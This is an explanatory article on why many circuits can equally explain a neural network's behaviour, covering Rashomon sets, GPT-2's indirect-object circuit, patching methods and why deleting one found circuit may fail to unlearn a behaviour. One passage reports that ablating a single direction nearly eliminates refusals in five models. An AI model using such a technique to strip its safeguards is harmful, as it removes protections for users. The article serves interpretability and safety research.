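# Equally good explanations of AI models and the limits of localization-based unlearning, editing and auditing

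## Background: how many models and many explanations can fit the same evidence

In neural network research, localization means identifying the parts of a trained model that are responsible for a behaviour or a piece of knowledge. Several safety methods start with it. To remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model ("unlearning"), engineers may look for the parameters that hold it and overwrite only those. To correct a single fact ("editing"), they may look for where the model stores it and make the change there. An auditor may trace a decision to a few components and record this as evidence of how the system works.

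This plan assumes that there is only one such part, though people rarely state the assumption. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, observe that researchers seem to assume explanations are unique. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that researchers write of "the" circuit for a task, as if each model had exactly one. If the assumption is false, a search returns one of several acceptable answers, and which one it returns may depend on chance details of the search. An engineer who deletes the part the search found may then leave the behaviour intact, because another part that the search missed can also produce it. Similarly, two auditors could file different explanations of the same model that both pass the same test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) attempts to measure the consequences for auditing.

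Statisticians noticed a closely related problem much earlier, which is that many different models can fit the same data set about equally well. Much of today's vocabulary comes from them, but it needs some adjustment before it applies to the inside of a neural network. A concrete example of a network makes the adjustment easier to follow.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A well-studied one is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and is tiny by current standards. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. Their standard example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). According to *CircuitKIT*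 (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of work, no other task in the field has been replicated as often.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, then updates that list step by step. The updated list at each position is called the *residual stream*. Each layer has *attention heads*, twelve in GPT-2 small, which move information between positions. For example, a head at the final "to" can bring in information from "Mary". Each layer also has an *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP block takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it.

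Because outputs accumulate in this way, any component can in principle affect any component in a later layer. Each connection is an *edge*, and even a small model has thousands of them. A *circuit* is a subset of the components and edges proposed as the explanation of one behaviour.

After its last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured performance on IOI as the correct name's logit minus the other name's. They generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across these sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

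Their circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main pathway has three steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

### Ablation, patching and gradients

Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. The simplest method is *ablation*, which switches the component off by replacing its output. Wang and colleagues first replaced outputs with zero and got noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the usual average value. They then replaced each output with its average over a reference set of sentences that had the same grammar as the IOI sentences but three unrelated names. The choice of reference set matters because an average over the IOI sentences themselves would have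 kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to work out.

Ablation can also test a whole circuit. Researchers switch off everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. A circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely its performance matches the full model's. When Wang and colleagues left only the circuit's 26 attention heads active, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance. They kept all the MLP blocks running, and the model cannot do the task without them, so the result is only about attention heads.

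*Activation patching* is more selective. It takes three runs of the model:

1. a clean run on the original sentence, with all internal values saved;
2. a corrupted run on a sentence that lacks the relevant information, for example one with three different names;
3. a patched run, in which the researcher copies one component's value from one of the earlier runs into the other and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

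Copying a corrupted value into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary, which it is if the preference for "Mary" collapses. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the preference. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to chosen paths between components.

Patching thousands of edges one at a time is slow, so a third family of methods estimates the effects with gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output score changes when an internal value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the gradient at that edge by the difference between its corrupted and clean values. This estimate assumes that the score changes linearly,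 and it is inaccurate where the score doesn't. EAP-IG refines the method by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. The automated method ACDC avoids the approximation by patching edges one at a time and discarding those with the smallest measured effect.

Each of these procedures produces a list of parts, but a single run doesn't show whether a different list would have passed the same test. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that when several routes through the network can do the same work, a greedy pruning method has to keep some and drop others, and that small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps.

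### Many good models for one data set

The older problem is that many models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one incident. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) considered the search for the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 candidates, and typically many of them fit within 1% of the best. He sketched three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so an analyst would draw different conclusions from each about which variables matter. Breiman found the same effect in neural networks. When he trained a small network 100 times on the same data with different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

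Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against the common practice among statisticians of fitting one equation and treating it as a description of nature. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates his argument that if many different models are equally good, the analyst cannot tell which of them generated the data.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a definition. The *Rashomon set* is

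R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

Here F is a class of models fixed in advance, L is the loss (a measure of error), E is the average over the population, f_ref is a reference model and ε is a tolerance. The set contains every model in the class whose average loss is at most ε above the reference model's. If the reference is the best model in the class, these are the near-best models. Fisher and colleagues allow other references because the best model is usually unknown.

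The size of the set depends heavily on how the analyst defines it. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained two classes of model to predict a car's actions from the traffic around it. They counted a model as part of the set if it reached 95% of the best performance in its class. All 100 tree-based models qualified, but only 32 of 116 graph neural networks did.

Two models can both belong to the set and still rely on different facts. Suppose a lender has records of 100 loans, showing whether each borrower had missed a payment elsewhere and whether their account was overdrawn. Fifty borrowers had both problems, and 45 of them defaulted. The other fifty had neither, and 5 of them defaulted. Model A predicts default for anyone with a missed payment, and model B for anyone with an overdrawn account. The two models make the same predictions on all 100 loans and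 are wrong on the same 10.

Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on an input by scrambling that input, so that it carries no information about the outcome, and dividing the model's error after scrambling by its error before.

| | Error on the records | Expected error with missed payments scrambled | Expected error with overdrafts scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 10% |
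| Model B | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Model A's reliance on missed payments is 5, and model B's is 1, which means none. *Model class reliance* is the range of this number over the whole Rashomon set, here from 1 to 5 if the class contains only these two models. If the top of the range were near 1, the lender could drop the input and lose little accuracy, whichever good model it used. If the bottom were high, every good model would rely heavily on the input. A range from 1 to 5 means the records do not determine how much a good model relies on missed payments. An applicant with a missed payment and a healthy account will get opposite predictions from the two models.

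Models A and B agree about the borrowers on file, but equally good models often disagree even about the cases in their data. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define *predictive multiplicity* as competing models with almost equal accuracy giving conflicting predictions for individual cases. Their toy example has 100 points and four linear classifiers, each of which classifies 75 points correctly, the most any linear classifier can on those data. Any two of the four disagree on 50 points. In records used to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for more than 17% of the people. For 44% of the people, the prediction depended on which of the competing models one picked.

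*Underspecification* is a related property of the training procedure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Their clearest example is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, case counts grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only that rate. Many pairs of β and D therefore fit equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

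D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks, and showed that stress tests can distinguish models that perform about equally well on ordinary tests. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images. They also trained versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

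Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* that having more near-best models does not necessarily mean more disagreement among them. Varying only the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks than varying only the order of the training data, but the networks from varying the weights disagreed more in their predictions. It seems wise to treat the number of acceptable circuits and how much they differ as separate questions too.

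### Three kinds of multiplicity

A team about to edit a deployed model has one network with fixed weights and needs to know whether several explanations fit it. This is *explanation multiplicity*, which differs from Breiman's multiplicity of equally good models. The term can be confusing because it is used in two senses. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) lists explanation multiplicity among the ways in which equally good models differ from one another, while *Explanation Multiplicity* uses the phrase for a single model. The single-model sense is the relevant one for interventions on an existing model.

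In the simplest example, from Wang and colleagues, a network has two identical, separate circuits that run in parallel and are joined by an OR, so the answer appears if either circuit produces it. The behaviour survives when everything except one circuit is ablated, whichever circuit is kept. An analyst who stops after finding one has a perfectly faithful explanation but has missed half of what the network does. The two directions of patching also give different results. Corrupting one branch changes nothing, so noising finds neither, while restoring either branch in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so denoising finds both. Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate circuit in some very small trained networks and found many with no error.

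Two different circuits do not always conflict, though. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible only when they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or locations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another. Circuits found on different variants may therefore both be correct for their own inputs.

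Many good models can fit the same data even if each has only one explanation. In the lending example, models A and B fit the records equally well, but A only checks for missed payments, so there is only one way to explain it. A single model can also have several explanations. If training always produced the same OR network, that network would still contain two sufficient circuits. The two kinds of tie also have different causes. The lender cannot choose between A and B because the records include no borrower with only one of the two problems, and a few more loans might settle the choice. An analyst with full access to a network can run any input and inspect any internal value, so if two circuits remain tied, the criterion is probably too weak to separate them.

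In a third kind of multiplicity, many interventions produce one behaviour. When Wang and colleagues altered the information about the position of "John" in the output of the early heads that detect the repetition, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the later S-Inhibition Heads. The explanation is not in dispute, because the early heads feed the later ones and intervening on either can disrupt the behaviour. A successful intervention at one location is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour is located only there.

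An intervention that has little effect can also mislead, because on its own it can make an important component look almost irrelevant. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads, the last step of their circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally contribute little, did the copying instead.

The Rashomon idea does carry over from models to circuits, provided that faithfulness takes the place of loss. Let M be the fixed model, let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is active, and let k be a limit on the circuit's size. The counterpart of the Rashomon set is then

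R_M(ε) = { C within M : size(C) ≤ k and |F(M) − F(C)| ≤ ε }

The 26-head circuit belongs to this set if ε is at least 0.46 and k allows 26 heads, and so does any other circuit within the size limit that matches the model as closely. Without the size limit, the whole model would always qualify, because it is perfectly faithful to itself.

The substitution changes what "equally good" means. Loss compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes, such as who defaulted, which the lender does not decide. Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model it came from, so a circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Faithfulness also depends on the analyst's choices about what to put in place of an ablated output, which sentences to average over, and whether to leave the MLP blocks on. Each of these choices can change whether a circuit belongs in the set.

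## Deciding what counts as an equally good explanation

To find out whether a circuit has rivals, an analyst must decide which candidates to consider, what test they must pass, how strict the threshold for passing is, and how much two candidates must differ to count as rivals.

### Which candidates to consider

Candidate explanations may be sets of attention heads, neurons or edges, and analysts usually want small ones. "Small" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes them using a toy network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six components. Component v1 outputs x2. Both v2 and v3 output x1. Both v4 and v5 output x1 XOR x2 (1 when exactly one input is 1), and v6 always outputs 0. The network outputs the XOR of all six values. The duplicates cancel, so the result always equals x2.

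Component v1 alone therefore reproduces the network perfectly. So does the pair v2 and v4, because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is x2. There are 64 subsets to check, and the number that qualify depends on what the analyst requires:

| Requirement | Meaning | Subsets that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Matches the network on every input | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Faithful, and dropping any one component breaks it | 8 |
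| Subset-minimal | Faithful, and no smaller circuit inside it is faithful | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | Faithful, and no faithful circuit anywhere is smaller | 1 |

Requiring the smallest circuit gives a unique answer here, but the uniqueness comes from that requirement, and the network still has other ways to arrive at x2. A common greedy search, which drops one component at a time as long as the circuit stays faithful, would not find the smallest circuit. It would drop v6 and then stop at five components, because dropping any one of those would make the circuit unfaithful.

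### Which test to use

Méloux and colleagues used three measures in their study of very small networks. *Circuit error* is the proportion of inputs on which a circuit's output differs from the full network's. It doesn't measure what happens inside the circuit, so an analyst who wants to know the algorithm also needs a *consistent mapping*. A mapping gives each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a rule for reading its activation as 0 or 1. It is consistent if, on every input, the bit read from each neuron matches its gate's output for the bits that feed into it.

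A circuit can have zero error and still have more than one consistent mapping. One example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden neurons. Neuron h1 adds the two inputs, h2 is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the output is h1 − 2·h2.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we read any value above zero as 1, h1 is an OR gate and h2 is an AND gate. The output fits the gate "h1 and not h2" in all four rows. It also fits "h1 XOR h2", because the two gates differ only when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, and no input produces that combination.

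The third measure, *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), can separate these two readings. In an *interchange intervention*, the analyst runs the network on one input, overwrites a neuron with its value from a run on a second input, and makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) defines IIA as the proportion of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm then agree, whichever of the algorithm's variables the analyst swaps. Suppose the first input is (1, 1), the second is (0, 0), and the analyst swaps h1. Then h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, so the network outputs −2, which reads as 0. The gate "h1 and not h2" also gives 0, but XOR gives 1. Over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, "h1 and not h2" scores 100% and XOR scores 87.5%.

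The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the original output. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and new ones. But the preference hardly changed when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions. These neurons have nearly the same activation whatever the question, so zeroing them removes a constant that the answer depends on, and there is no sign that it removes information about a specific capital such as Paris. An analyst who used only zero ablation would probably conclude that these neurons help the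 model recall capitals.

Whether an explanation counts as equally good also depends on the range of inputs it is tested on. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in image classifiers by checking sample images, then used verification software to check whether each circuit stayed within tolerance for every small change to those images. For a network that reads handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits did. When they built this verification into the search, all the circuits passed, but they averaged about 16 neurons instead of 13, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

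### How close is close enough

A small change in tolerance can change the explanation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the IOI task in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed. They ran a model on one sentence but, at the last token, replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those heads' outputs from a second sentence with a different answer. The set passed if the model then ranked the second sentence's answer above the first's more than a fraction τ of the time.

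With τ at 0.9, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other five models needed two. A model of this size has 10,296 pairs of heads, and in each of the five exactly one pair passed. So a pretrained language model can have a unique smallest explanation, at least for one task, one type of component and one threshold. With τ at 0.95, some of the five needed three heads. In one model, the number needed at this threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task stayed about the same.

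Candidates close to the threshold are also hard to classify. He and colleagues prove that the number of interventions needed to show that a set passes grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold, so halving the distance takes about four times as many interventions. Researchers usually estimate a circuit's score on a batch of prompts and compare the estimate with the threshold. With 100 prompts, this method accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point, and with 2,000 prompts it still accepted 16%. A list of near-ties may well include a few circuits that actually fall below the threshold.

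Ruling out every rival explanation takes more work than finding one. An analyst needs only one example to show that some set of two heads passes, but must exclude every smaller set to show that nothing smaller does. In audits of seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 claims of the first type with between 32 and 45,000 interventions each. Excluding every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Showing that an explanation is unique also requires ruling out all the alternatives, so it is likely to take many interventions too.

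### When two candidates are rivals

Two candidates can look different but be the same explanation. In the XOR network, an analyst could swap the labels on h1, reading high values as 0 and low values as 1. The OR gate would become a NOR gate, but the computation would be the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. They estimate this from the similarity of models' internal representations, without first writing down the algorithm.

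Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider representations in which each block of coordinates stands for one concept. They prove that an analyst can re-express the values inside a block by any reversible rule, or move the coordinates to other positions, without changing the meaning of any intervention on a concept, provided that the label moves with the block. They also prove that any other reversible change breaks at least one explanation that someone could have built on those blocks. For example, if x1 and x2 are separate blocks and the analyst replaces x1 with x1 XOR x2, the command that used to set x1 to 0 now copies x2 into x1.

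Whether two explanations count as rivals also depends on their purpose. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable as samples from a single class. That seems reasonable if the goal is only to know the algorithm. But editing and unlearning require choosing which weights to overwrite, and circuits in different places lead to different edits. For these purposes, such circuits are rivals even if they run the same algorithm.

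### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained tiny multi-layer perceptrons (plain layered networks without attention) on Boolean functions such as XOR. Because the networks were so small, the team could check every candidate explanation instead of a sample. They did this in two ways, each corresponding to a way researchers look for explanations.

The first approach locates circuits before interpreting them. It lists the possible subnetworks, runs each on every input (two binary inputs give four combinations), and keeps those with zero circuit error. For each of these circuits, it then tries the possible ways to read the neurons as logic gates and keeps the consistent mappings. One small XOR network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

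The second approach starts with candidate algorithms for XOR, tries mapping their intermediate steps to different groups of neurons, and keeps the mappings with perfect IIA. It counts only minimal mappings, which contain no unnecessary neurons. In the same network, Méloux and colleagues found 159 of these for only two candidate algorithms. The stricter test therefore greatly reduced the number of explanations, but still left far more than one.

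The counts rose steeply as the hidden layers became wider. The median went from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Some of this growth comes from neurons that make no difference, such as component v6 in the toy network above. Each one can be included in a circuit or left out, which doubles the number of faithful circuits. But the number of minimal mappings, which exclude such neurons, also grew. Wider networks therefore probably contain more real alternatives, since they have more neurons that can stand in for one another.

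The counts fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several functions at once, probably because a circuit then had to reproduce several outputs, and neurons that one function didn't need were needed for another.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, supports the same conclusion. Larger hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks led to a single causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits. The follow-up also tested training methods that encourage sparse networks, including L1 regularization, which penalizes large weights and drives many of them to zero. These methods correlated only weakly with uniqueness, so an engineer can't rely on sparse training to leave just one circuit.

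These results are hard to extrapolate to large language models. A large language model is much wider than the toy networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but it also learns many different tasks, which should reduce it. The toy experiments do not show which effect is stronger. They also test every possible input and require zero error, whereas an analyst of a language model has to test a sample of inputs and tolerate some error. Bayat Makou and colleagues and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) both report structurally distinct circuits for the same task in pretrained language models, which is some direct evidence that the problem persists.

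### Sufficient sets and removal sets

Most of the tests above check for a *sufficient set*, meaning components that preserve a behaviour when the analyst ablates everything else. Unlearning requires a different set, called a *removal set*, meaning components that stop the behaviour when the analyst ablates or overwrites those components and leaves the rest of the model running.

If a behaviour survives whenever at least one sufficient set is intact, then a removal set, whose ablation stops the behaviour, must contain at least one component of every sufficient set. Otherwise some sufficient set would still be running in full, and the behaviour would survive. Conversely, ablating any set that contains at least one component of every sufficient set stops the behaviour, because the components left running cannot form a sufficient set.

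A *hitting set* of a collection is a set that overlaps every member of the collection. The removal sets are the hitting sets of the sufficient sets. Hadad and colleagues prove a version of this for the smallest sets, and also the reverse, that the smallest circuit is the smallest set that overlaps every set capable of blocking the behaviour.

For example, take four components, a, b, c and d, whose minimal sufficient sets are {a, b}, {c, d} and {a, d}. Ablating any one component leaves at least one of these intact. Of the six possible pairs, three stop the behaviour:

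| Ablated | Still running | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | c, d | Survives |
| a, c | b, d | Stops |
| a, d | b, c | Stops |
| b, c | a, d | Survives |
| b, d | a, c | Stops |
| c, d | a, b | Survives |

The minimal removal sets are therefore {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}. Suppose a search returns {a, b}, which is a perfectly faithful circuit. If an engineer deletes a and b, c and d still run and the behaviour survives. The behaviour also survives if the search returns {c, d} and the engineer deletes that. Deleting the returned circuit removes the behaviour only if the search happens to return {a, d}.

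So removal at one place tends to fail when there are many sufficient sets. If no two of ten sufficient sets share a component, any removal set needs at least ten components. But when there are many removal sets, an intervention can succeed in several places. In the example, {a, c} and {b, d} have no components in common, and removing either set works.

A behaviour can have many successful interventions without having many explanations, as the early and late heads in the IOI circuit showed. If a behaviour needs three steps in a row, removing any one of them breaks it, but the only sufficient set contains all three. If three components can each produce the behaviour alone, there are three sufficient sets, and the only minimal removal set contains all three components.

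In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to edges. A minimal faithful circuit needs every edge into an AND gate but only one edge into each OR gate. To stop the behaviour, an engineer needs to cut only one edge into each AND gate but every edge into each OR gate. The researchers found that OR gates in language models typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different necessary functions. Most automated methods rely on noising. With noising, greedy searches find only some of the edges into an OR gate, and gradient estimates such as EAP find none.

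The distinction changes how to read a second experiment by Yavuz, which gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their values with those from a question about the first step only. This usually made the model rank the first step's answer ("Simba") above the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting all 12 changed the ranking, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

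These subsets are removal sets for the original answer. If two removal sets have nothing in common, every sufficient set must include something from both. Such removal sets are therefore better evidence of a chain of necessary steps than of several independent mechanisms that back each other up. This inference is not certain, because the overwritten values also raised the score of "Simba" by about as much as they lowered the score of "Scar", so the intervention added something as well as removing something.

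The derivation treats behaviours as on or off, but real behaviours fade gradually. Suppose an analyst calls a circuit sufficient if it keeps 87% of the performance, but an engineer wants performance below 10%. Disabling at least one component of every such circuit guarantees only that performance falls below 87%. To get below 10%, the engineer has to disable part of every circuit that could keep even 10%, and there may be many more of those. A search for rival circuits before a deletion should therefore use a much looser tolerance than a search for one good explanation.

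### Components that suppress the answer

The derivation assumes that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, a property Hadad and colleagues call *monotonicity*. Only half of the argument depends on this property, the claim that every removal set must include a component from every sufficient set. Their toy network violates monotonicity. Component v1 alone is faithful, but v1 and v2 together are not, because v2 flips the answer whenever x1 is 1.

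Language models can violate it too, because some of their components make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the name they attend to. They speculated that these "Negative Name Mover Heads" make the model less confident, which would reduce its penalty when it is wrong.

Suppose a behaviour appears when a score is at least 3. Component a adds 4 to the score, b adds 2, and a suppressor s subtracts 2. The full model scores 4, and a alone also scores 4, so {a} is a sufficient set. If an engineer ablates b, the score drops to 2 and the behaviour stops, even though the removal set {b} does not hit {a}. The ablation works only because s is still active, so the behaviour could return if later training weakened s.

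The same problem appears in real measurements of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one inside it that left out the Negative Name Movers and the backup heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. With a tolerance of 0.2, only the smaller circuit would qualify.

Hadad and colleagues describe a stricter test that guarantees monotonicity. The circuit must match the network for every combination of values that the other components could take within a range that includes their normal values. Adding a component to the circuit then cannot break the match, because the test has already covered the value that component takes. The test needs formal verification, which is still impractical for the most capable models. With the tests that people use on language models, trying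 a proposed removal set on the full model seems safer than deriving it from a list of circuits.

### Whether uniqueness is necessary

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation does not need to be unique, as long as it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this pragmatic attitude with constructive empiricism, the view in the philosophy of science that a good theory has to predict what people can observe but does not have to describe unobservable reality accurately. On this view, an engineer can use a set of features to predict and steer a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

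For some purposes, it makes little difference whether another explanation is equally good. An engineer who has stopped a behaviour by ablating a set of components in the full model has little need to know whether another set would have worked too. For example, when He and colleagues removed a single direction from the residual stream of each of five models that usually refuse harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Someone who wants to disable refusals needs only one direction that works.

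The reply is much less convincing when the explanation is a sufficient set. In the four-component example, {a, b} predicts the network's behaviour perfectly. It also offers a kind of control, because an engineer can ablate everything else and keep the behaviour. But deleting {a, b} does not remove the behaviour. Similarly, an auditor who finds a sufficient circuit that ignores an applicant's gender has not shown that the model ignores it, because another sufficient circuit may use it.

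A pragmatist could fairly answer that {a, b} was never a good explanation by pragmatic standards, because it gives the wrong prediction about what happens when someone deletes it. But this makes the standard much harder to meet, because an analyst can't predict the result of every possible deletion without knowing all the sufficient sets, or something equivalent. Uniqueness is then not the issue, since an engineer can handle a hundred sufficient sets if one ablation disrupts them all, but can fail with two if they know about only one.

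Wang and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, called *completeness*. The circuit and the full model should still perform alike after the analyst ablates the same components in both. Their own circuit seemed to pass when they chose the components at random or ablated whole classes of heads. When they searched for sets that would expose a difference, they found some that left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original 3.56.

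## Searching a language model for rival circuits

Wang and colleagues' completeness test looks for places where a circuit behaves differently from the model. It doesn't search for a second circuit that works as well as the first. Méloux and colleagues could do that in their tiny networks by checking every candidate, but a language model has too many candidates to check. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges if each attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. (Queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and values are what it copies from them.) Any subset of these edges is a candidate, so there are about 2^32,500 candidates.

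A more practical approach is to find one circuit and then search again while discouraging reuse of its edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does this in GPT-2 small.

### Learning which edges to keep

The search builds on DiscoGP, a method introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024). DiscoGP can prune individual weights as well as edges, but the team used it only on edges. Used in this way, it leaves the model's weights alone and learns a *mask*, which is a switch for every edge. An edge with its switch at 1 works normally, and an edge with its switch at 0 passes on nothing. On/off switches have no useful gradient, so the method trains them indirectly:

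1. Each edge e has an adjustable number l_e. The higher the number, the more likely the edge is to stay.
2. At each training step, the method adds random noise to l_e, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and keeps the edge if the score is above 0.5.
3. The model runs on task examples with only the kept edges, and the method computes a loss.
4. The method works out the gradient as if the score itself had multiplied the edge, and uses it to adjust every l_e at once.

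The loss has three terms. The fidelity term is low if the kept edges reproduce the model's behaviour on the task, and the sparsity term is low if few edges are kept. The completeness term is low if the discarded edges do badly on their own. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains that this term pushes the discarded edges' predictions towards random guessing.

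To find a rival to a circuit R, the team started again with a fourth term:

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) × (sum of σ(l_e) over the edges e in R)

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and σ(l_e) is the probability that edge e stays. Each edge of R that the new search reuses therefore adds a penalty, but the search will still reuse an edge if doing so lowers the other terms by more than that penalty.

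DiscoGP's circuits must work with every other edge set to zero, and the team calls such a circuit a "sheaf". Circuits from patching methods such as ACDC often fail this demanding test of sufficiency, because the patched values still carry much of the original information.

### Two circuits that share 96 edges

On IOI, the search found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. When run alone, each circuit ranked the correct name above the incorrect one in every test sentence. The circuits share 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%, which the team describes as close to the overlap expected by chance.

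A random choice of 1,289 of the 32,500 edges would include about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 = 46 edges of the first circuit, an overlap of 1.9%. The real overlap is about twice that, at 96 edges. The standard deviation of the random count is only about 6.5 edges, so chance would almost never produce 96. "Close to chance" is fair in the sense that both overlaps are small. But about 50 more shared edges than chance predicts remained despite a penalty meant to remove them, which suggests that some edges are hard to replace.

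This also seems to be the least similar pair the team found. They ran two series of 20 searches, one with the penalty and one in which only the random seed changed. The first two circuits in each series overlap much more:

| Pair of IOI circuits | Edges in each | Shared | Expected by chance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar pair | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 | 4.1% |
| First two with the penalty | 918 and 949 | 213 | 27 | 12.9% |
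| First two with only the seed changed | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 | 18.5% |

Without the penalty, runs of the search select the same edges about eleven times as often as chance would predict. But two runs that differ only in their seed still share less than a fifth of the edges that either selects, so the search is far from converging on one circuit.

Across all 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appear in at least one circuit appear in every circuit. When only the seed changes, the figures are 20 of 6,560. The team concludes that the searches do not converge on a common core. The ratio is weak evidence for that, because adding circuits can only shrink the set of edges they all share and enlarge the set that any of them uses. The overlap is also greater than chance would produce, which suggests that there is a common core. Twenty random sets of this size would have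 no edges common to all of them and would cover about 14,300 edges in total. The shared set reached 11 edges with the sixteenth circuit, and the last four circuits left it unchanged. When the team ran a shared set of 11 edges on its own, it still got over 90% of sentences right.

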